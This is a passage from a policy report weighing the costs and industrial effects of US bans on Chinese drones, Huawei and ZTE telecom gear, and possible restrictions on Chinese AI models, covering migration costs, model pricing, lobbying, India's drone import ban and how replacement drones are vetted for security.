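Interior's exception for firefighting let pilots keep flying Chinese drones, but it did not let the department buy more. According to Futurism, an internal memo from 2020 warned that refusing to buy fire-starting drones would transfer risk to firefighters in crewed aircraft. Futurism also cites a report that Interior expected to complete only 28% of its planned burns that year. Four years later, GAO found that bureaus short of drones were using helicopters for some of this work, which puts three people at low altitude, sometimes in poor visibility.

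Uncertainty about future rules added to the cost. Since February 2024 Interior has been allowed to buy cheaper Chinese drones for fire work, but an official told GAO that the department was reluctant to do so because Congress might later ban their use. Some Geological Survey offices had lost interest in buying expensive approved drones because another order might shut down the programme.

In May 2021, an Interior Department review concluded that the department's existing security measures were enough, partly because most of the land its drones fly over is open to the public. The department kept its non-emergency flights grounded for another 17 months, losing surveys for what was, by its own assessment, little gain in security.

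### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks has a clearer budget than any of the drone bans. Congress provided $1.9 billion for it in 2020. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the carriers' approved estimates at $4.98 billion. The FCC could therefore promise only about 39.5% of that amount at first, and some carriers delayed the work for lack of money. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

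The final budget was 2.6 times the first one, but the increase only brought the programme up to the carriers' original estimates. Congress had started with too little money. The final cost is still uncertain. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, 30% of the total.

Most of the carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish replacing the banned equipment. By mid-June they had finished the work for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. The FCC extended the deadline for 26 recipients in May and another four in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). About 35% of the carriers that filed the latest progress reports were having trouble getting new equipment, up from 17% in the FCC's previous report. They complained of long delivery times, competition for equipment and prices that had risen since they applied. Others were short of workers,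 delayed by bad weather or waiting for permits.

A telephone network is harder to replace than a drone fleet. Engineers have to change radios on remote towers while customers keep making calls, and a late site can hold up others that depend on it. Replacing an AI model involves no towers or building permits, so these delays are a poor guide to how long that would take.

### How companies use Chinese models

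The companies that answered the House investigation use Chinese models mainly for large volumes of routine work. Besides its assistant for guests and hosts, Airbnb runs a version of Qwen that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap".

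DoorDash gives its simpler AI tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026), which cites CNBC. DoorDash's AI research team said that K2.6 did better than the Anthropic models it had used before, and cost less. The team said the same of Anthropic's Fable 5, so an American model also offered better results at a lower cost for at least some of DoorDash's work.

For some start-ups, the savings decide whether the business makes money. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for AI models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3. Harvey might have achieved something similar with a cheap American model, but a ban that took effect before it found one would have been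 very expensive.

Many companies mix cheap and expensive models. According to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), Cursor priced building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer model. Cursor sells Composer, so it had reason to choose a flattering example. A ban on Chinese models would affect only the cheap part of such a mix.

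DoorDash's estimate of up to six months applied to only one deeply embedded model. The company told the investigators that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The difference probably depends on how much the company has built around each model. If software only sends a model a question and displays the answer, engineers can often switch models and check the results. If a company has trained a model on its own data and adjusted other software to suit it, engineers have to repeat that training and retest the whole system. Airbnb trained its summarising model on its own data, so that model is probably one of the slower ones to replace.

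DoorDash made the estimate itself and had reasons to understate or overstate the time. A short estimate would make the company look less dependent on China, while a long one would make a ban look more costly. The estimate did not include the price of running the replacement.

### Current prices and rankings

Developers charge for AI by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. They usually charge less for the text a model reads (input) than for the text it writes (output). Output prices vary widely.

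| Model | Developer | Weights | Price of a million output tokens | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anthropic, US | Closed | $50.00 | ChinaTechNews, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Open | $15.00 | ChinaTechNews, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI, China | Open | $4.40 | ChinaTechNews, July 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | Open | $3.00 | Amazon's own cloud, December 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | Open | $0.87 | ChinaTechNews, July 2026 |

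Amazon released Ergo on December 1. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists nine companies that host it. The cheapest charges $2.70 per million output tokens, and Amazon's cloud charges $1 per million input tokens.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens to finish a job. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured the average cost per task in its main set of tests. Kimi K3 cost $0.94, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 $1.80. At those costs, a company switching from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have paid only about 11% more per task. The firm had found larger gaps a few months earlier, when three leading Chinese open models cost between one-sixth and half as much as comparable closed ones.

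Chinese models still lead the open-weight rankings. In the ranking that the House committees consulted, the best American model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, Bot Mutiny reports. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, ranks an American model higher. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, followed by Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. Another edition of that ranking has a Tencent model tied with Kimi for first. Positions in these rankings can change within weeks.

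Ergo narrows the gap further, according to Amazon (2026), which published scores for Ergo and its rivals. The table shows four of the tests.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, office automation | 73.3 | 70.0 | Independent public leaderboard |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 77.9 | 74.2 | Amazon |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing | 35.7 | 21.3 | Amazon |
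| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | Amazon |

A company using Kimi for office automation would lose little by switching to Ergo, but a laboratory using Kimi for scientific computing might lose a lot. Amazon also reports that Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per software task, about 10% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro (Yang, 2026, *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo*). Amazon chose those tasks and profits from Ergo's success, so the 10% figure is less reliable than the independent scores.

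### A worked example

A company can estimate the first-year cost of leaving a Chinese model by adding the extra running cost to the migration cost. The extra running cost is the number of tokens the company uses in a year multiplied by the difference in price per token between the new model and the old one. The migration cost is what the company pays engineers, once, to make and test the change.

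Suppose a company uses 10 billion tokens a month and the new model costs $1.20 more per million tokens. The company pays an extra $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year. If four engineers work on the migration for six months and each costs $20,000 a month, the migration costs $480,000. The extra token spending would take more than three years to reach that amount.

The next table uses the prices above instead of the illustrative $1.20. It applies the output price to every token. This exaggerates the differences, because input tokens cost less and most businesses send a model more text than they get back.

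| Change of model | Price difference per million tokens | Yearly running cost at 10 billion tokens a month | Yearly running cost at 1 trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | $1.20 more | $144,000 | $14.4 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro to Ergo | $2.13 more | $255,600 | $25.6 million |
| GLM-5.2 to Ergo | $1.40 less | Saves $168,000 | Saves $16.8 million |
| Kimi K3 to Ergo | $12.00 less | Saves $1.44 million | Saves $144 million |
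| DeepSeek V4-Pro to Fable | $49.13 more | $5.9 million | $590 million |

For the smaller company, moving from DeepSeek to Ergo costs about $736,000 in the first year, and engineering accounts for about two-thirds of that. At 100 times the volume, the move costs about $26 million, and engineering accounts for less than 2%. Above about 19 billion tokens a month, the price difference between the models adds more to the first-year cost than the migration does.

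These volumes are plausible. Airbnb's two Qwen systems handle about 330,000 exchanges and summaries a day. If each took 3,000 tokens, which is a guess, Airbnb would use about 30 billion tokens a month.

The large savings in the table are somewhat doubtful. If Ergo were $12 cheaper than Kimi for the same work, companies would soon leave Kimi even without a ban. Amazon's own figure of about 10% per task, for a newer Kimi model, suggests that most of the saving would disappear in practice. The $590 million cost is unrealistically high, because no sensible company would move a trillion tokens of routine work a month from one of the cheapest models available to one of the most expensive.

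Companies that run a model on rented or owned computers, as Airbnb and DoorDash do, pay for the computers rather than paying the developer per token. An American open-weight model of similar size and speed should cost them about as much to run, so switching would mainly mean spending engineers' time and accepting any loss in quality. The price difference matters more to companies that buy access by the token, particularly if a ban pushes them towards a closed model because no open one is good enough.

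### Who pays

| Case | Who pays to replace the product | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's public drones | Local agencies and the state | Up to $25,000 a drone until the money ran out |
| Interior's drones | The department's own budget, and the public through cancelled work | None |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | The federal government, for smaller carriers | All approved costs, from 2025 |
| DeepSeek in civilian agencies | The agencies | None known |
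| Private use of Chinese AI models, if banned | The companies that use them | None proposed so far |

The FCC repaid the $3.08 billion it had borrowed for the Huawei programme from an auction of radio spectrum in June 2026, which raised $3.57 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. The money therefore came from bidders rather than taxpayers, although the government could otherwise have spent it on something else. Larger companies fared worse than small ones. The FCC had enough left to cover only about 30% of the approved costs of Level 3, a big network operator.

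The House chairmen warn that if Chinese AI models become entrenched, removing them will cost taxpayers billions, Smalley reports. Taxpayers would pay only if Congress chose to compensate companies, as it did for rural carriers. Rural carriers had a strong case because some serve places with little other coverage and could not have afforded to replace the banned equipment. DoorDash would find it harder to make that argument. The recommendations described by reporters would help American developers build models but would not pay anyone to stop using Chinese ones.

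Many companies would also have to switch models for the total to reach the size of the Huawei programme. At $480,000 each, $5 billion would pay for more than 10,000 difficult migrations, and DoorDash described only one difficult migration among its many uses of Chinese models. Higher running costs could add up faster, because companies would pay them every year.

### Whether delay raises the bill

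The chairmen's case for acting early assumes that a ban costs more the longer a government waits. That is true when people keep buying a product that lasts. The Interior Department's four main drone bureaus were buying about 230 drones a year before the grounding. If the department had waited another year and the bureaus had kept buying at that rate, it would have had about 230 more drones to replace, at a cost of about $3.5 million in 2023 prices.

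But acting in 2019 caused problems too. Interior grounded its fleet before the Pentagon had published its first list of approved small drones, so for some time it had almost nothing suitable to buy. Approved drones had become more reliable by 2024, although their average price had not fallen. If Interior had stopped buying Chinese drones in 2019 but kept flying the ones it had, it would have flown most of the surveys it cancelled, and the aircraft would have worn out within a few years anyway. Arkansas took roughly this approach with its four-year phase-out, while Florida made its agencies ground working aircraft and then paid for new ones.

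Evidence from the Huawei programme only partly supports the chairmen's argument. Nobody knows how much an early ban on purchases would have saved after accounting for the higher price of other suppliers' equipment. The clearest evidence that delay raised costs comes from the years after Congress had decided to act, when the price of replacement equipment rose while the programme was short of money.

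Over time, some changes raise the cost of replacing Chinese AI models and others lower it. More American companies use Chinese models every month, and those that train a model on their own data are creating more of the systems that take months to replace. But the alternatives are getting cheaper. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, describes Ergo as part of a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI. A company that had to stop using Kimi in April 2026 would have had a worse selection of American open models than it has in December.

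Companies also often change models voluntarily. Moonshot went from Kimi K2.6 to K3 to K3.1 Pro between April and November 2026, and a company that wants the improvements has to test each new version. If a ban gave companies until their next planned model change, they would have done much of the testing anyway. An immediate ban would cost more, particularly for the few deeply embedded systems.

The Chinese government could impose the same costs without an American ban if it stopped Chinese developers from releasing their best models abroad. DoorDash's engineers would eventually have to do the same six months of work, but they could choose when to start.

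## Whether bans built a domestic industry

Bans on cheap Chinese products make buyers pay more, partly so that American companies can grow. Supporters of the drone restrictions expect American makers to sell more once Chinese drones are unavailable, and to lower their prices as sales grow. American makers have expanded since 2017, but mostly through military orders, and they still depend on Chinese parts.

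### What officials wanted for American makers

President Trump's executive order of June 6, 2025, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), called for more domestic drone production and more exports. The FCC closed the market to new foreign drone models six months later. The order directed every agency to choose American-made drones over foreign ones as far as the law allowed, and the Pentagon to put American companies first. It also directed the government's export lenders to back American makers with loans, guarantees and equity investment. The buying preferences disadvantaged Norwegian drones as well as Chinese ones.

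Trump added tariffs on August 13, 2026. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) sets a 100% duty on docking stations, some parts, drones heavier than 25 kilograms and drones with thermal cameras. The duty is 25% on smaller drones and, from February 2027, on a further group of parts. The 100% duty covers many of the products that the FCC had proposed three weeks earlier to take off sale.

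Allies face a lower duty, at most 15% on drones from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland, and at most 10% on British ones. Importers get these rates only if they certify that substantially all the critical parts come from the United States or those partners, so a French drone with Chinese motors would probably pay the full rate. A company that commits to building an American factory can import duty-free during construction.

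Trump justified the tariffs on security as well as industrial grounds, citing a finding that some foreign drones send data to their makers. But a tariff does not make those drones safer. The tariffs make more sense as a way to move factories to the United States, and the law behind them lets a president treat economic welfare as part of national security. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commerce Department loosened export controls on American commercial drones the same day, which helps the companies protected by the tariffs sell abroad.

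The Pentagon provides much of the demand. Its Drone Dominance Program runs competitions called Gauntlets for small attack drones and places orders with the companies that score best. According to DroneXL, the historian Chris Miller wrote in the Financial Times that the program plans to buy 300,000 of these drones by 2028. Experts quoted in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) see the competitions as part of a wider change in how the Pentagon cultivates start-ups.

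### Who lobbied

Skydio had the most obvious reason to want DJI banned. It spent more than $500,000 a year on lobbying in 2022 and 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Skydio CEO Denies Lobbying to Get DJI Drones Banned in the US* (2024). Its chief executive, Adam Bry, testified before the House China committee in 2024, while Congress was considering the bill to put DJI on the FCC's list.

In DroneDJ's *'We had nothing to do with it'* (2024), Bry denied that Skydio had pushed for that bill. In *Testifying for the China Select Committee and Policy Restrictions on Chinese Drones*, he pointed out that government action against Chinese drones began before Skydio had a product. He acknowledged discussing the risks of Chinese drones with policymakers and said he had told them that any restriction should come with a long transition and money to help users switch.

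The point about timing is right for the Army's 2017 order but does not cover the laws that followed. Bry's preferred policy would also have helped Skydio, because grants for sheriffs to replace DJI drones become revenue for whoever sells the replacements. DroneXL calls Skydio the company that lobbied hardest for restrictions on DJI. The spending figures show that Skydio lobbied, but not what it lobbied for.

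Other American companies lobbied too. BRINC, which makes drones for emergency services, began lobbying in 2023 and spent around $240,000 that year, according to The Droning Company, a trade blog. Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, lists Axon, Skyways and Neros among the firms active on drone policy. Neros makes attack drones, so it had more to gain from Pentagon orders than from a rule that stops hobbyists from buying DJI drones.

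DJI spent more on lobbying than any of them. It spent over $1.5 million in 2023, three times as much as Skydio, according to Videomaker's *Skydio CEO denies Skydio lobbied for DJI drone ban*. By the autumn of 2025 its total since 2016 had passed $17.4 million, according to Legis1. In 2022 it hired two firms to oppose the ban on federal purchases. The firms argued that police and fire services needed DJI's drones because they were better and much cheaper than American ones (Sevastopulo, 2022). The Washington Examiner's *Chinese military companies have already spent over $1 million lobbying Congress* reports that DJI later fought the Countering CCP Drones Act.

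DJI outspent its rivals on lobbying and still failed to stop the restrictions, so spending alone does not explain them. Members of Congress had their own reasons to be tough on China. American manufacturers probably had more influence on the form of the rules, particularly the exemptions for drones with a high share of American parts, than on whether they were adopted.

### What American makers have produced

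The Pentagon's first Gauntlet, which ended in March 2026, provides some of the best public figures on American output. Eleven companies won orders for a combined 22,320 drones that a pilot flies into a target by live video. They were to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) checked the programme's public tracker on August 25, more than five months after the Gauntlet ended, and found that the companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60%, and only three had finished.

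Neros was the first to finish, with 2,400 drones by early July, and won a bonus order for 2,000 more. Some of the other deliveries were still awaiting inspection, so soldiers could use fewer than 13,440 drones. Roblin attributes the delays mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors, navigation systems and other parts that comply with the ban on Chinese components. According to Roblin, American companies can now assemble these drones at close to Russian and Ukrainian prices, but suppliers of approved parts cannot meet demand.

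War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) cites an estimate that Ukraine aims to make more than seven million attack drones in 2026. That is about 19,000 a day, so the Gauntlet winners delivered fewer drones in five months than Ukraine plans to make in one day. Ukraine reaches this scale partly by using cheap Chinese parts, which American law forbids the Pentagon to buy.

The Pentagon has responded by ordering more drones. After the second Gauntlet in September, it planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). It has also begun to support parts makers directly. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* describes conditional Pentagon backing, announced in August, for the drone company PDW to expand component production. Roblin notes that officials knew about the parts shortage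 when they designed the programme and hoped large orders would persuade suppliers to build factories.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions on parts can create suppliers. War on the Rocks counted 17 American companies that make flight stacks, the hardware and software that control a drone in the air, and credited the Pentagon's 2020 ban on Chinese flight stacks. It also found that the Pentagon had only recently closed a loophole for motors, which are among the parts now in short supply. The contrast between flight stacks and motors suggests that the ban helped, but the number of companies is a poor measure of output, and much of the data is self-reported. By June 2026 the government had approved 67 complete drones and 135 companies selling parts.

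The bans' results are much weaker in the civilian market. *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026) reports that DJI still sold more than half of all commercial drones in the United States in June 2026. Earlier estimates of its share were higher, but they used different definitions, so the difference doesn't prove that DJI lost ground. Bry told customers in 2024 that Chinese makers were rapidly losing share to Skydio and other Western companies. That may be true among the police forces and utilities he sells to. Skydio has left the consumer market, and no American company has taken DJI's place there.

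Prices have not fallen to DJI's level either. *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the restrictions are raising costs for police forces already short of money.

Miller attributes the gap to scale. A company can justify designing its own chips and other parts only if it can spread the cost over many drones, and DJI sells far more drones than anyone else. American makers can't match its prices until they sell in large numbers, and civilian customers won't buy in large numbers until prices fall. Military orders can raise sales before prices fall, but a drone built to hit a tank is very different from one a roofer would buy, although the two can share motors and batteries.

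According to the proclamation behind the August tariffs, the commerce secretary found, nine years after the Army's first ban, that domestic companies did not make enough drones or parts to meet national-security needs. He also found that many American drone makers were highly dependent on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. Officials had reason to stress the industry's weakness because the administration wanted the tariff, but the Gauntlet deliveries also suggest that the industry was weak.

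The FCC's market-wide ban can't explain much about the state of the domestic industry yet, because it is less than a year old and older DJI models are still on sale. Earlier tariffs did little to build the industry. Trump's first administration put a 25% duty on Chinese drones, and DJI moved production to Malaysia. Miller found that by 2024 the value of Malaysia's drone exports to the United States was three times that of China's. The new tariffs would be harder to avoid that way because they apply to drones from any country.

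### How China cut off Skydio's batteries

On October 11, 2024, China imposed an embargo on Skydio. China cited arms sales to Taiwan and barred Chinese companies from certain dealings with Skydio and other American defence firms, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports. Skydio said its only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency.

Skydio assembled its drones in the United States and had moved most of its parts suppliers out of China. But it bought all its batteries from a single Chinese provider, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, Bry told customers that they would get one battery with each drone and that he did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. Skydio extended software licences and warranties for affected customers. A drone with one battery has to land and recharge after each flight,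 which seriously limits its use in a long search for a missing person.

China's action against Skydio exposed a weakness in the American restrictions on DJI, although China said it was not responding to those restrictions. A police force that replaced its DJI drones with Skydio's still depended on a different Chinese supplier for batteries.

China has also tightened its broader export controls in steps. It restricted exports of drone parts from September 1, 2024, about six weeks before the Skydio embargo. From April 4, 2025, it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which electric motors need. China makes about 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to an Indian industry paper quoted in Business Standard's *Indian drone makers push to indigenise supply chains amid China curbs* (2026). In October 2026 it announced tighter rules that took effect on November 18. DIGITIMES's *China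 tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) reports that they cover complete aircraft, critical parts, software and technical knowledge above set thresholds.

The rules require a licence for exports but do not ban them outright. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying the government would approve applications that met the requirements. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) lists some of the controlled items, including drones that can fly for three hours or more beyond the operator's sight, drones with spray tanks above 80 litres, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft.

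Two of these features, spraying and flying in groups, also appear in the FCC's July proposal on "military-grade" drones. The US and China seem to agree on which civilian drones could become weapons, although China set minimum sizes and the FCC's list would include even a small crop sprayer.

The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that the Chinese controls cover parts Russia uses in its attack drones and that Ukraine welcomed them, so they are not a reply to the United States alone. Whatever China's reasons, American makers still have to plan for not getting a licence. Those that use Chinese magnets depend on a supply that China can cut off, as Skydio did with batteries.

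### India banned imports first

India has had a market-wide ban for longer than the United States, and it combined the ban with a subsidy. It simplified its drone rules in August 2021 and announced the subsidy that September. On February 9, 2022, it banned imports of finished drones from every country, with exceptions for defence, security and research, but still let manufacturers import parts. The aviation ministry said the aim was to promote drones made in India, NDTV reported.

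The subsidy was 1.2 billion rupees (about $16 million at the time) over three years, which the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2023) described as nearly double the industry's combined turnover. To qualify, a company needed value added of at least 40% of its sales. An official told Business Standard that the import ban would push local makers to join the scheme.

The industry grew very fast. Smit Shah, president of the Drone Federation of India, says annual revenue rose from 600 million rupees in 2021 to between 30 and 40 billion in 2025, at least a fiftyfold increase, and credits the simpler rules, the subsidy and the ban together (IANS's *Rs 60 cr to Rs 4,000 cr revenue*, 2026). But Shah represents the industry, and the starting figure looks too low. The 23 companies the government had chosen for its subsidy by July 2022 alone had sales of 880 million rupees in the year to March 2021, according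 to IndBiz's *Aviation Ministry adds 23 beneficiaries under PLI scheme for drones* (2022).

The same 23 companies sold 3.19 billion rupees' worth in the following year, which ended on March 31, 2022. The import ban had been in place for only seven weeks by then, so it cannot explain most of the increase. The increase does not prove that the subsidy worked either, because the companies had grown before the government picked them, and fast-growing companies are more likely to qualify. The simpler rules, which opened much more airspace to drones, may have caused much of the early growth by creating customers.

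The government paid out only about half of the subsidy. A minister told parliament during the 2025 financial year that companies had received 606.2 million rupees, Deccan Herald reported. The three years of payments equal about 2% of one year's revenue at the 2025 level. Officials later acknowledged that the scheme's procedures were too burdensome for start-ups and planned a new scheme, according to PSU Watch's *Govt plans new PLI scheme for drones sector*. The money may have mattered to small companies in 2022, but it is too little to explain as much growth as Shah describes.

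Indian companies learned to assemble drones, but most of the important parts still come from abroad. Business Standard quotes the federation's estimates for 2026.

| Part | Share that Indian makers import |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation modules | 90 to 95% |
| Flight controllers | 80 to 90% |
| Brushless motors | 70 to 80% |

India's government has kept requesting Chinese products. The federation found 689 public tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or parts, 580 of them from army units, according to Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026). The federation wants those orders for its members, but its count is easy to check because the tenders are public.

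IANS's *India's defence drone industry gains momentum* (2026) reports that military orders now drive much of the industry's growth. In CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026), experts say that unpredictable orders and imported parts could hold the industry back. Business Standard's *Drone startup funding slumps in 2026* (2026) reports that investment in drone start-ups has fallen. This drop came while the import ban was still in force, which suggests that the ban is not the industry's main support.

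### American AI starts from a different position

The American drone company with the most to gain from a ban denied asking for one, but OpenAI proposed a ban on some Chinese AI models in writing. According to the Cato Institute, OpenAI's March 13, 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas on an AI action plan proposed banning Chinese-made models that breach users' privacy and pose security risks, including theft of intellectual property. The privacy concern applies to DeepSeek's app but not to a model running on an American company's own server. A ban based on intellectual property theft would protect American developers more than users. OpenAI is one of those developers, and it sells access to models that compete with free Chinese ones.

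The leading American developers, including OpenAI, were already ahead in the most capable models and still are, so they did not need a ban to catch up. American developers are weaker in open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post names Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as American examples, but Chinese models are more popular and have generally ranked higher.

American companies have the engineers and money to build such models, and better chips than their Chinese rivals. Drone makers, by contrast, had to start almost from nothing on motors and batteries. But AI companies often lack a commercial reason to publish the weights. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model loses sales when it lets customers download it. Nvidia and Amazon have a better reason to publish, because Nvidia sells the chips that run models and Amazon rents out the computers.

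This makes protection a less suitable tool for AI than it was for drones. If Washington banned Chinese models for everyone, some businesses would switch to American open models and others to closed ones. The ban would also remove the cheap competition that gives American companies a reason to publish weights. A sheltered AI company could then profit without releasing any open models, whereas a drone maker sheltered from DJI still has to build drones to profit.

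Amazon's Ergo weakens the case for protection. Amazon released it on December 1, 2026, when private companies could still use any Chinese model and no federal programme for open-weight developers was in place. Ergo came close to the best Chinese open model on office tasks and was cheaper than some of its rivals. Google also released Gemma 3, which the Cato Institute cited as an example in 2025, without protection from Chinese competition.

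The threat of restrictions may have contributed to Amazon's decision. The House chairmen published their report 11 days before the release, too late to have influenced it. But their investigation had begun in April, and customers worried about a future ban are a good market for an American model. Amazon also rents out Chinese models, so it earns money whether its customers choose American or Chinese ones.

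### What Washington is offering AI developers

The federal computing resources and agency purchasing that the House chairmen requested would help American developers without giving them a protected private market. So would the promotion of American open models in the bill that The Star reported in September.

Subsidising computing is sensible because training is expensive and developers must pay for it before they have customers. Those that give their models away also have fewer ways to recover the cost. India's experience suggests keeping the application process simple, since the companies that most need help are the least able to handle the paperwork.

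It is harder to build an industry through government purchasing in AI than in drones. The Pentagon is by far the largest American customer for small attack drones, so its orders can decide which companies survive. Federal agencies are a much smaller part of the AI market, where companies like Airbnb and DoorDash choose their own models. Agencies can also comply with a rule against Chinese models by buying closed American models instead of open-weight ones. The chairmen's request that agencies use open-weight products would address this, but a few agencies' orders would not by themselves persuade a bank to follow.

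### If Beijing limits its own models

American companies that build on Chinese models face a risk similar to Skydio's. The export restrictions Beijing proposed in October for advanced models might develop as its drone controls did. China began by requiring licences for some drones and parts in 2023, then added to the list over three years.

A cut-off would do less immediate harm in AI. Skydio could not ship full kits without new batteries, but a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it for as long as it likes. The loss would come later, when rivals had better models and the developer's next release stayed in China. Bry expected new battery suppliers in about six months, which is also DoorDash's estimate for replacing its most deeply embedded model. DoorDash could keep using the old model during those six months. But a company that reaches a Chinese model through the developer's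 own API would lose access immediately.

Beijing has reasons to hesitate before restricting foreign access to its best AI models. Its official policy is to build an open-source ecosystem with international influence, which it can't do while keeping those models at home. Restrictions would also give American open-weight developers the protection that Washington has so far declined to provide. Companies using Chinese models would need replacements, and Amazon and Nvidia would be ready to supply them.

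### Protection, purchasing and subsidy

The table separates the three kinds of support, which politicians often discuss as one policy.

| Kind of support | American drones | Indian drones | American open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from imports | Bar on new foreign models since December 2025, tariffs since September 2026 | Ban on finished drones since February 2022 | None in the private market |
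| Government purchasing | 22,320 attack drones ordered in the first Gauntlet, about 60,000 planned after the second | Growing military orders, which experts call unpredictable | Requested by the House chairmen |
| Subsidy | Conditional backing for an $820 million expansion at PDW, duty relief for new factories | 606.2 million rupees paid by the 2025 financial year | Federal computing, also requested by the chairmen |

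Pentagon purchasing accounts for most of the measurable growth in the American drone industry. Neros and the other Gauntlet winners expanded to fill Pentagon orders, which barred Chinese parts and so created demand for domestic ones. Protection therefore helped within the military market, but there is little sign so far that it has produced an American drone for ordinary buyers. The subsidies for parts factories are too new to judge.

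India's import ban probably helped its companies sell drones at home, but it left them dependent on foreign parts. The American ban is a more serious attempt to fix that problem because it also covers critical components, though one drawback is the Gauntlet delays.

AI policy follows the purchasing and subsidy side of the drone programme, supported by procurement bans. OpenAI's 2025 proposal came closest to copying the programme's protection from foreign competition, but Washington has not adopted it. On this evidence the chairmen have picked the more promising tools, but the drone case gives no reason to expect quick results. When the first Gauntlet ended, the Pentagon had banned Chinese drones for nearly nine years, and its suppliers still could not find enough motors.

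## What bans did to security and safety practice

Banning a drone does not necessarily make its users safer. A police force that replaces a DJI drone still has to protect a radio link, an app and stored video, and the new drone may protect them better or worse. There appears to be no published comparison of data losses or hijacked flights before and after an agency switched drones. The best available evidence comes from how officials vetted the replacements and what testers found in them.

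### How the Pentagon vets a drone

The Pentagon's Blue UAS list grew out of the 2019 ban on Chinese drones and parts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Good Day for the Blues?* identifies the first five makers as four American companies and France's Parrot. They worked with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to meet the law's requirements on parts and cybersecurity. In December 2025, DIU handed the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military suppliers (DIU 2025).

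According to ExecutiveGov, a company that wants its drone on the Pentagon's list now submits a checklist and hires a recognised assessor, who examines the drone against the defence act's standards and files a report. Drones can also qualify through Green UAS, a certification run by the industry association AUVSI. The Pentagon adds those drones to its list automatically and also accepts AUVSI as an assessor, DroneLife reports. This speeds up the vetting, but AUVSI's members benefit when drones pass.

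Colonel Dustin Thomas, who commands the DCMA unit in charge, described the vetting in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Blue UAS Shift*. It mainly covers foreign ownership or influence, the supply chain, "basic cyber compliance", and a physical teardown to confirm what the drone contains. These checks go beyond country of origin, but most of them establish who made the drone and its parts. The teardown improves on paperwork, since an assessor who opened Odyssey's drone might have spotted its resemblance to a foreign product before the FCC approved it.

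The cyber check is harder to judge from outside. *Securing UAS Fleets from Cyber Attacks* (Sugg, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green UAS includes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and a review of the maker's own security. It is unclear how demanding the Pentagon's check is for other drones, or whether assessors repeat it when a maker changes the software.

Many civilian buyers have only the seller's word that a drone is "NDAA-compliant", meaning that it meets the rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress never created an agency to certify this, DroneXL points out. Even when the label is accurate, it covers where the parts came from, not whether someone can hack the drone.

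### Flaws in drones that met the rules

For the FAA, Sugg and colleagues tested five drones that met the requirements of the Blue or Green lists. The most common weaknesses were factory-set network names, login details and passwords for the root account, which has full control of the system. Attackers can often find such passwords in manuals online. One drone did much better, partly because its maker supplied a random password in the packaging.

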